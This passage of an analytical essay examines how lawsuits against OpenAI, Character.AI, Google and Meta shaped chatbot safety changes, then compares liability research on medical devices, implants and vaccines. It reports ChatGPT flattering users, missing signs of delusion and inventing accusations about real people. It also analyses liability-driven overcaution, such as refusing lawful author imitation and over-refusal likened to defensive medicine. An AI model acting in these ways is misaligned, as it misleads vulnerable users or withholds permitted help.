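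*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces this approach to New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. Forty-two states are also investigating OpenAI.

In the October complaints, the attorneys general say that OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research was part of a façade of safety. A company can avoid that charge by doing the research or by never promising it. The attorneys general also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Unlike an award of damages, that order would make continuing the work conditional on success in alignment research. OpenAI replied that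 it had already built protections for children and wanted industry-wide policies (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

### ChatGPT and people in crisis

OpenAI had begun to change how ChatGPT handles distress before the Raines sued. In April 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. In early August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was developing tools to detect distress.

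OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, the day the Raines sued. The post said the company had planned to wait for its next major update before saying more, but was speaking now because of "recent heartbreaking cases". A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan for the next 120 days and said the work was already under way.

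The first results came in late September, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a routing system. The system may pass messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 that handles them with extra care. Some paying customers objected to getting a model they had not chosen. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* describes ChatGPT telling a man to breathe and assuring him that he was safe after he mentioned that a storm had knocked over his plant.

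OpenAI then added parental controls on 29 September. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off its memory. Linking also reduces graphic content and romantic or violent role-play. If OpenAI's systems detect a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and may alert the parent. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that determined users can get around these protections. The teenager also has to accept the link and can later undo it, although the parent is then notified.

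The most substantial change was a retrained version of ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 3 October 2025. More than 170 mental health experts had helped OpenAI train the model to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards professional care. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's standards became 65–80% less common.

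The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of answers following OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts related to psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency. Failures fell by about nine-tenths for psychosis but only three-fifths for suicide. OpenAI wrote the rules and ran these tests. Outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found a smaller gain, with GPT-5 giving 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. Even this smaller gain would be a large improvement, and OpenAI achieved it by changing the model's weights.

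In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the version at the centre of the coordinated suits, from ChatGPT, saying that few people still chose it. In May, it announced that adults could name a friend or relative for the company to alert if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

Safety summaries, also from May, are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over a long conversation, where each message may look harmless on its own. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, so they don't seem to make ChatGPT much less useful. They cover only self-harm and harm to others for now, but the company may try similar methods for biology and cyber security, so research on one kind of harm might later help reduce others.

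In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, when it says it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. The court soon ordered OpenAI to keep the account closed, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Closing the account didn't improve the model, but it was probably the right response to one dangerous user.

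### Keeping teenagers away

Character.AI first tried to make its chatbots safer for minors. The week Garcia sued, it announced changes to the models minors used, a notice after an hour of continuous use, and a pop-up that directed people to a crisis line. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it announced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI abandoned that approach and announced that from 25 November nobody under 18 could hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In the meantime, it limited teenagers to two hours a day. They could still use the app to create videos, stories and other content. The company attributed the decision to questions from regulators and recent news reports. It also promised to fund a non-profit laboratory for research on the safety of AI entertainment.

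A ban of this kind changes the activity level. It prevents further harm to teenagers who obey it, including harm that nobody knows how to eliminate through training. It also takes the product away from teenagers who used it happily, and some of them will lie about their age or move to another chatbot.

OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but restricts what they can do with it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a version for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. This version may not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It steers students towards working through their homework instead of simply giving them the answers.

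Ortutay (2026) gives the main restriction in the title, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*. When OpenAI was planning the teenage version, The Brew News reported that the chatbot would refuse to discuss suicide with teens even in fiction, and quoted Altman as putting safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". In the launch announcement, OpenAI promised only that safeguards would "reduce exposure" to harmful content.

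OpenAI has probably lost little business because of these restrictions. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. But the restrictions limit the help ChatGPT can give a teenager who wants to write a story about a friend's death. They also limit what it can do for an adult it mistakes for a minor, since OpenAI has said it will apply the teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age.

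### Medical and legal advice

OpenAI dealt with the risk of bad professional advice by changing its terms. Since 29 October 2025, its usage policy has barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaved, though some lawyers mistook the policy for a ban on legal advice and celebrated. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked.

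Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government said OpenAI's terms place more responsibility on the user and make malpractice harder to claim, since a claim requires some kind of agreement to give professional advice. They said OpenAI might even countersue a user for breaking the terms. The terms do not make ChatGPT's answers more accurate. Oliver Roberts, one of the lawyers, doubted that they would work as a defence and expected them to hurt people who represent themselves in court, who will keep using ChatGPT anyway.

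The lawsuits have continued. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI tells users in its terms to involve a licensed professional, but according to Law360, the parents of the woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence.

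OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep answering medical questions. In May 2025, before any of these suits, it published HealthBench, a large test it developed with physicians to evaluate medical answers. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records. Demand for the product explains OpenAI's research on medical accuracy at least as well as liability does.

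### False statements about real people

Defamation is the only area in which a court has ruled on a developer's precautions. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, even though the journalist soon established that the answer was untrue and never published it.

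In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* without a trial. It gave several reasons, each sufficient to defeat the claim. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI repeatedly warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had produced evidence of its extensive work to reduce errors, and Walters had not identified what a reasonable company would have done differently. Finally, the court found that he had no recoverable damages.

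Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would sometimes make false statements. The judge replied that this standard would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care would satisfy it. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about this kind of release.

The ruling gives developers some reason to improve their models, because OpenAI's work on reducing errors helped it win. But it gives them a stronger reason to display warnings, which cost almost nothing and would have defeated this claim even if OpenAI had done no such work. The reasoning also applies poorly to other harms. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes might make a journalist cautious, but it will do little for a man who already believes his mother is plotting against him.

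Developers have also used the blunter method of blocking certain names. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had described him as a convict in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write his name. It did the same for Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment, and for a few other people. The filter only suppressed output, so the model was just as likely to invent accusations about everyone else. The filter also could not distinguish the mayor from any other Brian Hood.

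In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a Google model for software developers, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could chat with it, and said it had never intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions. The removal reduced the number of people who might casually ask Gemma about a senator, but Google left the model unchanged and still let developers use it through other channels.

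Robby Starbuck sued Google over similar fabrications about a week before the senator's complaint, and that suit is still going ahead. He had also sued Meta, which settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Meta said it had made its answers more accurate while working with him, so the suit against Meta may have led to some improvement, although the company gave little detail.

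### Authors and their styles

Authors and publishers have filed far more suits than injured users. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Latest U.S. Map of All Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026) counted 85 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by 25 February 2026, and 112 worldwide. In April 2025, a judicial panel sent pretrial work in a series of suits against OpenAI to a federal court in New York, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

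Most of these disputes concern the books that companies copied to train their models. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes two June 2025 rulings by California judges as the first detailed analyses of that issue. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence might win by showing that AI could flood the market with competing works.

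A model's outputs can therefore matter even in a dispute about training. In October 2025, the judge in the New York litigation also allowed authors to pursue a claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their copyright.

In July 2026 ChatGPT became much less likely to imitate authors. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reports an audit, published on 15 July, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. Twelve days later, journalists found that it was also avoiding requests to imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. If someone asks for a chapter in the voice of Stephen King, it offers atmospheric small-town horror instead.

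ChatGPT told one journalist that it could not closely imitate Agatha Christie because her works were still under copyright. The Next Web concludes that OpenAI now bases this restriction on whether an author's work is still under copyright. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Dickens's novels are out of copyright. American copyright law does not protect style, although a close imitation can infringe if it is too similar to a particular work.

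The refusal therefore blocks a good deal of lawful writing. It also doesn't undo the training on authors' books, which is the main wrong alleged in most of the suits. It could still help OpenAI in court by making it harder for authors to show that ChatGPT produces substitutes for their work.

### The changes by type of harm

The table sorts the main changes by how they work. A dash means none of the changes described above belongs in that cell. Some measures could go in more than one row.

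| Type of change | Self-harm, delusions and violence | Medical and legal advice | False statements about people | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and warnings | Break reminders (OpenAI, August 2025) | New usage terms (OpenAI, October 2025) | Notices that ChatGPT can be wrong | – |
| Access limits | Parental controls (OpenAI, September 2025); no open-ended chat for minors (Character.AI, November 2025); GPT-4o removed (February 2026) | – | Gemma withdrawn from AI Studio (Google, late 2025) | – |
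| Output blocks | Restricted topics and role-play for teenagers (OpenAI, August 2026) | – | Certain names blocked (OpenAI, by late 2024) | No imitation of named authors (OpenAI, July 2026) |
| Better detection | Routing and alerts to parents (September 2025); safety summaries and trusted contacts (May 2026) | – | – | – |
| Retraining | Default model updated (OpenAI, October 2025) | – | Work to reduce errors, credited in *Walters* | – |
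| New research | Non-profit laboratory (Character.AI, October 2025); work with psychologists and tests for under-18s (OpenAI, August 2026) | Medical test, before the suits (OpenAI, May 2025) | – | – |

Companies have made the widest range of changes in response to cases involving self-harm and delusions, including the only large retraining that a company has described in detail. The most common changes are access limits and detection. For medical and legal advice, OpenAI changed its terms but kept answering questions. Defamation cases have led mostly to warnings and narrow restrictions, and copyright cases to a refusal.

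This pattern fits the earlier argument about what developers lose by refusing requests. OpenAI loses little by blocking questions about a particular Australian mayor, which few people ask, or requests to copy Stephen King, since ChatGPT can still write other horror stories. Refusing all medical questions would lose it many customers. Users may show distress in any conversation, and a refusal may itself do harm, so a developer that wants to keep a general chatbot on the market has to teach the model to recognise distress and respond well.

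The table's row for new research has few entries. Character.AI announced its laboratory on the same day as its ban on teenage conversations, so the research did not prevent the ban. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) promises better evidence about young people's use of AI, which is useful but is not research into why models go wrong. The table probably understates the amount of new research, because a company can announce a block the day it takes effect, while research may take years and has no obvious date.

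### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

The Raines' lawsuit probably did not prompt the retraining of October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company was already working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, before the Raines sued. The retrained model appeared 38 days after the suit, and OpenAI could hardly have recruited 170 experts, written the tests and retrained the model in that time. The seven November suits came a month after the retraining, so they could not have prompted it either.

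The Raines' suit may still have made OpenAI move faster, since the company said recent cases had led it to speak sooner than planned. But bad publicity can drive customers away even without a lawsuit. Newspapers reported the suit the day it was filed, and other stories were already circulating. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) mentions a New York Times essay by the mother of a 29-year-old woman who had confided in ChatGPT before her death.

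Regulators and lawmakers were also acting on chatbot safety. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its parental controls while both were deciding whether to let it restructure. In October California passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

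Meta also announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025. The tracker of early November listed no product liability suit against Meta over a chatbot, so a company could make this kind of change without facing such a suit. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's use of its social media platforms, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI might have seen from the settlement how much such claims could cost, but it had been planning the teenage version for almost a year.

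Liability may have prompted a change even if the change came before the company's first lawsuit, because the expectation of being sued can deter a company too. OpenAI's lawyers could read about *Garcia* ten months before the Raines filed, and they could see that GPT-4o had the flaws a plaintiff would describe. A company in litigation also has an obvious reason to say it was already working on the problem. The dates show only that particular suits did not start particular projects.

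The evidence that legal pressure caused the change is stronger for the narrow blocks. Hood threatened to sue before users found that ChatGPT would not write his name. The refusal to imitate dead authors appeared within two weeks in July 2026, and ChatGPT gave copyright as the reason, although models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. OpenAI did not answer journalists' questions about the refusal. No comparable change in public opinion or regulation explains the timing.

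The July audit suggests that companies facing similar suits can choose differently, though its 35 answers are thin evidence. Google's Gemini imitated living authors without any visible hedge, although Google faces its own suit from publishers. Anthropic's Claude also complied, with a caveat about originality, after the company had agreed to the largest copyright settlement of the three. Claude's response fits Anthropic's constitution, which warns against advice made overly cautious by fear of liability.

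### When moving away from refusal becomes the complaint

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm in the months before Adam's death. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse requests that promote or encourage self-harm. The family says later changes made the model try to comfort users and keep them talking instead. They now accuse the company of intentional misconduct, a more serious charge than their earlier one of reckless indifference (Jungco, 2025, *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*).

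The allegation is powerful because a refusal would have ended conversations that went terribly wrong, but refusing is not necessarily the better policy. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and receives a curt refusal may tell nobody else, while a good reply can lead that person to a crisis line or a relative. In Adam's case, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from talking to his mother. A jury could find that OpenAI replaced refusal with something better in principle but did it carelessly, without enough testing of long conversations. That verdict would encourage developers to test such changes properly.

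If a verdict found OpenAI at fault simply for abandoning refusal, any developer that taught its model to answer a sensitive question would be creating evidence against itself, while one that had always refused would have no such change to explain. OpenAI's retraining in October 2025 took the approach that the Raines criticise, teaching ChatGPT to calm a distressed person and guide them towards help instead of ending the conversation. In OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model still got about one in eleven answers about suicide wrong, and the family of someone who received such an answer could make the same complaint.

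## Liability and innovation in other industries

Chatbot developers have faced injury suits for little more than two years, which is too short to show much about how liability affects their research. Manufacturers, doctors and drug companies have faced such suits for decades, and economists have measured how they responded. Moderate liability has usually coincided with more research and safer products. But some companies stopped selling a product or material because lawsuits threatened to cost them more than they earned from it.

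### Why research can rise and then fall

Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School did several of the main studies. Their survey, *Punishing Robots* (2019), starts from a simple model. A product earns b before legal costs and injures somebody with probability r. Each injury costs the firm an average of H in damages, staff time and lost reputation, so the firm's expected profit is b − rH. The firm can also try to invent a replacement. It chooses the probability of success, x, and pays x²/2, so each further increase in x costs more than the last.

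The firm should raise x until the marginal cost of success equals the extra profit from the new product, which gives x = (b_new − b_old) + (r_old − r_new)H. Higher liability therefore encourages research into products safer than the old one and discourages research into riskier ones.

In this model, a firm whose research fails keeps selling the old product. Real firms can also stop selling it, which changes the prediction. As an invented example, suppose the old product earns $0.4 million and has a 30% chance of injuring someone, while the new one would earn $0.5 million and have a 10% chance. The last two columns show the chance of research success that the firm would pay for.

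| Cost of an injury, H | Profit, old product | Profit, new product | Chance of success, if the firm must keep selling | Chance of success, if it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.4m | $0.5m | 10% | 10% |
| $1m | $0.1m | $0.4m | 30% | 30% |
| $2m | −$0.2m | $0.3m | 50% | 30% |
| $4m | −$0.8m | $0.1m | 90% | 10% |

A firm that must keep selling its product does more research as liability rises. A firm that can withdraw its product does more at first and then less. When liability is $5 million, it does none, because even the safer product would no longer make money. The firm can avoid damages without research by withdrawing the old product, just as a chatbot developer can by having the chatbot refuse when refusing costs it nothing.

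### Research at large manufacturers

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found a similar rise and fall in research among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They compared what firms paid for liability insurance with their research intensity, which is research spending as a share of sales. At low to moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research. At the sample average, liability raised research intensity by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. At very high liability costs, the effect became negative.

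Liability was linked more strongly to research on products than to research on how to manufacture them. Viscusi and Moore connect this to the growing importance of design defects in product law. The pattern is encouraging for alignment research, which also changes the product itself.

But the 15% figure comes from comparing different firms, not from tracking the same firms before and after a change in the law. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate. He reports that industries with rapid technological change or many patents also have high liability costs relative to sales. If inventive firms attract more lawsuits, research and liability would rise together even if liability did nothing to encourage research.

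Economists also disagree about what the result implies. Galasso and Luo cite it as evidence against the common belief that liability discourages innovation. Viscusi, who helped produce it, emphasises the firms at the top of the range. He thinks American courts make excessive and unpredictable awards and treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones. He also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd's estimate that limits on liability prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. States choose whether to pass such limits, so other differences between states may explain part of that number.

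A company's liability costs can reach the top of the range even if it never loses a case. In another article, Viscusi describes how G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its Copper-7 contraceptive against four lawsuits. The product's annual sales were only $11 million, and Searle discontinued it. A negligence rule would not have solved this problem, because a company that takes reasonable care still has to pay for its legal defense.

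### Damage caps and the devices doctors buy

Liability can also affect research by changing what customers want. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied states that capped damages for pain and suffering, which often make up a large part of a malpractice award. They expected the caps to affect innovation mainly by changing demand from doctors, who buy medical devices and worry about being sued when a treatment goes badly.

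"Tort Reform and Innovation" (Galasso and Luo, 2017) examines whether US state caps on malpractice damages affected medical device patenting from 1985 to 2005, counting patents by the state where the inventor lived. Patenting was about 14% lower when a state had a cap, and most of the fall came more than five years after the cap began. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall. The effect was much stronger in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics.

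Galasso and Luo conclude that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce the risk of a bad outcome, and that inventors lose part of this market when a cap on damages reduces that fear. Caps had no significant effect on the patents that later inventors cited most or least, so liability had apparently encouraged many inventions of middling value but few breakthroughs.

This is some of the best evidence that liability for users can lead suppliers to do research. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies influence their chatbot provider in the same way. A hospital that has to pay for a diagnostic model's mistakes will pay more for a model that makes fewer, but it may also pay for features that protect it in court without helping patients. In Galasso and Luo's theoretical model, a doctor may choose a device of limited medical benefit because it carries little legal risk.

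### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. Galasso and Luo summarise the best-known measurement of this practice, a 1996 study by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan. It covered patients with serious heart disease on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Reforms that limited liability reduced spending on these patients by 5–9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

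Doctors are cautious even though insurance pays most malpractice damages, because insurance does not spare them the stress, lost time or harm to their reputation. One study of 40,916 doctors, which Galasso and Luo also cite, found that the average doctor spends almost 51 months of a forty-year career with an unresolved malpractice claim.

Later research found that capping damages had mixed effects on treatment. Ronen Avraham and Max Schanzenbach found in 2015 that after a state capped damages, heart patients became about 5% less likely to have a major intervention. The number of angioplasties, which open a blocked artery with a balloon, fell, but bypass surgery, which is more invasive and pays better, became slightly more common. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found in 2008 that caps increased the number of caesarean sections. Fear of lawsuits may have been keeping doctors from performing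 too many bypasses and caesareans.

Defensive medicine resembles overrefusal because the person who decides to be cautious avoids a legal risk while someone else bears much of the burden. An insurer pays for the unnecessary scan, and a user goes without the useful answer. The main difference is that a cautious doctor usually does more and gets paid for it, while a cautious chatbot does less. A closer match would be a chatbot that adds "see a doctor" to every answer about headaches, since this leads to appointments that its developer doesn't pay for.

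Kessler and McClellan's method is also more informative than a refusal test. They examined whether patients did any worse when doctors had less to fear from the courts, without trying to decide which treatments were unnecessary. Counting refusals cannot show whether chatbot users would do any worse if developers had less to fear from the courts.

### Device makers during a lawsuit

Medical device companies are the closest comparison to OpenAI, since patients sue them directly over products they designed. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; journal version 2026) tracks 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of the firms faced large groups of federal lawsuits, totaling more than 215,000 individual cases.

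The firms applied to regulators to sell new devices less often while they were being sued. In the types of device that plaintiffs sued over, a firm filed at least one application in 37% of the years without litigation and roughly 22% of the years during it, a drop of about 40%. The drop was about half as large for other firms making the same type of device. The litigation typically lasted around seven years, and applications returned to their earlier level around the second year after it ended.

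Falling sales or bad publicity might have caused both the lawsuits and the slowdown. When Galasso and Luo controlled for trends among each firm's most similar devices, the estimated effect halved and was only weakly significant. They then looked for changes in lawsuit rates that had unrelated causes. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that patients could not use state law to challenge the design of devices that had passed the strictest federal review, and suits over those devices became less common. Estimates based on this ruling, and on a federal database that hid some injury reports from plaintiffs' lawyers, were larger than the original 40%.

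The firms kept up their research during litigation. If anything, they patented more, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. Devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reports of death and injury, and serious harm made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo could not tell how many patients used each device, so smaller sales may explain part of the fall in reports. Smaller sales less easily explain why the share of serious harm fell, but it may have fallen because doctors stopped using the devices on their sickest patients.

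The firms therefore seem to have kept inventing safer devices but delayed releasing them. One likely reason is that a plaintiff's lawyer can present a redesign as proof that the original was defective. Applications recovered only after the litigation ended, however long it lasted, which suggests that firms were waiting for the courts as well as their engineers. The Raine family's argument about OpenAI's changing rules on self-harm could give AI developers a similar reason to wait.

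Publicity can encourage safety research too. Galasso and Luo found in an earlier study that news coverage of accidents with CT scanners led the whole industry to innovate more, particularly in features that reduce radiation. The effect of a lawsuit is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the news about it, even in industries with decades of data.

### A supplier with little to gain

The strongest evidence that liability can damage innovation comes from the early 1990s. Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its product in 1983. The implants later began to break apart inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer used in the implants.

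*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and that DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and other large suppliers did the same. In one industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a model in which buyers value a unit of material at anything from nothing to $1. Without liability, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of 40 cents, the best price rises to 70 cents and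 sales fall by two-fifths. If the expected legal cost is more than $1, no buyer will pay enough to cover it, and the supplier leaves the market.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own. After 1990, each category of implant received 0.56 fewer patents a year than the expected 1.54, a fall of 36%. American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. This supports the idea that the shortage of materials caused much of the decline. DuPont's own polymer research did not suffer, since implants had never mattered to its business.

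In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for medical implants they took no part in designing or making. Implant patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the implants that were never developed cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the injuries that faulty ones might have caused.

They also suggest that AI could produce similar cases, because large companies supply general-purpose models to many small firms. If a start-up's companion app harms somebody and the start-up cannot pay, the plaintiff will look for a richer defendant. Megan Garcia did this when she sued Google along with Character Technologies. A model provider that earns little from such apps could forbid them, and small developers would then lose products they might have made safe.

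### Vaccines before and after 1986

People often cite vaccines as proof that liability drives useful products off the market. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that between 1980 and 1984, lawsuits against the three makers of a combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from 4 to 73, and the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986, the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine each had only one maker. According to Econlib, an online economics library, rising liability costs drove out ten of the thirteen companies that had made vaccines for five serious childhood diseases.

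The timing of the decline in vaccine manufacturers suggests that liability was not the only cause. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026), an opinion piece that defends legal protection for vaccine makers, says that the number of manufacturers fell from 26 in 1967 to 17 in 1980, before the surge in lawsuits over the combined vaccine. It lists regulatory costs and poor returns as causes alongside fear of liability. The decline continued after Congress largely removed the threat of lawsuits, and only 12 manufacturers remained in 2002.

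In *Vaccine Supply*, Danzon and Pereira (2011) explain companies' exits from the vaccine market mainly by the cost of making vaccines. A company spends heavily on research and a factory, after which each extra dose costs little. When several companies sell similar vaccines to a few large buyers, competition can push the price so low that only one or two can cover their fixed costs. Using a century of American vaccine licences, Danzon and Pereira found that companies were more likely to give one up when they had more competitors, and that exits became more common after the mid-1960s. Strict product liability spread in that period, but the government also demanded better evidence from manufacturers and began buying vaccines in bulk. Danzon and Pereira could not separate the three effects, so liability may well have contributed, but nobody has shown that it was the main cause.

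Under the 1986 National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, people with vaccine injuries claim compensation from a federal fund without having to prove fault. Manufacturers can still be liable for avoidable injuries caused by their negligence or misconduct. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. From 1988 to 1992, the tax was $4.56 on the combined vaccine with a whooping cough component but only six cents on a version without it. The price of a vaccine could therefore reflect the cost of the injuries it caused, even though the manufacturer no longer had to defend most claims.

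Kim and colleagues compared 25 types of vaccine between 1980 and 1995. Companies produced more of the four types that the act protected from lawsuits, but output rose three to six times as much when Medicare began paying for a vaccine. Medicare's payments also led to more clinical trials of new vaccines. The act did not lead to more trials overall, and it increased development only for vaccines with a single manufacturer. These results come from a handful of vaccines, but they suggest that protection from lawsuits helped keep existing products available while doing little for research.

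The act does not seem to have made vaccines more dangerous. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, by Philipson, Sun and Goldman, found that when manufacturers' liability fell sharply in 1988, prices fell and safety did not change. They argue that if the FDA already requires manufacturers to make vaccines as safe as liability would, lawsuits only add to the price.

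### How far AI resembles these industries

A defendant that can redesign its product has an alternative to withdrawing it. Device makers could design a better hip joint, but DuPont could not make a jaw implant safe by improving a general-purpose polymer. AI developers are usually closer to the device makers, because they can retrain a model that flatters its users. Even a developer that only licenses its model to other firms can improve how the model behaves in their products. But when nobody knows how to prevent a failure, the developer is more like a vaccine maker whose product injures a few people no matter how carefully the company makes it.

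Withdrawal is the most worrying part of the comparison because a chatbot developer can block one kind of question in an afternoon and go on selling everything else. A device company that stops selling pacemakers gives up a business, and Searle gave up $11 million a year in sales. Online platforms have a choice similar to the chatbot developer's under American copyright law, which protects them from damages over what users upload if, among other conditions, they promptly remove material when a copyright owner complains. A platform has little reason to check whether each complaint is right, because removing a lawful video loses it one video among millions, while keeping an unlawful one may mean paying damages.

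If liability led AI developers to refuse more questions, the change would hardly appear in the data that economists have used. Viscusi and Moore measured research spending, and Galasso and Luo counted patents and new devices. An AI developer could raise its research budget and release a new model every few months while refusing more and more questions about medicine, and by these measures liability would appear to have encouraged innovation.

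Vaccines are a better guide to AI liability than most other products because they also benefit people who do not use them. A vaccinated child protects unvaccinated children, from whom the manufacturer earns nothing. Chatbots also benefit people other than their users. If the vaccine results carry over, protecting developers from liability would keep useful answers available, but paying for those answers would do more to encourage better ones.

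Philipson and colleagues' finding is harder to apply to AI because it depends on a regulator that tests products before companies can sell them. Ramakrishnan describes the equivalent regulation of AI development as "anemic". Without an agency like the FDA, lawsuits may be one of the few outside pressures on a developer to make its model safe, and removing them could lead to deaths.

AI also changes much faster than medical devices. A company can wait out seven years of litigation over a hip joint and still find customers for the next version. ChatGPT is only four years old, and a developer that released nothing for seven years would lose its customers. Developers are therefore unlikely to stop updating whole products while they wait for a verdict, though they might still hold back a single change that a plaintiff could use against them.

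## How lawsuits affect safety testing and disclosure

A developer that tests its model for a danger creates a record of what it finds, and a plaintiff may later use that record in court. A developer that fears lawsuits might therefore prefer not to run the test. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for AI, because society relies heavily on developers to discover how their models can go wrong. But a developer can also lose a case because it failed to test, and good testing is often its best defence. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether a plaintiff could prove the case without the developer's records.

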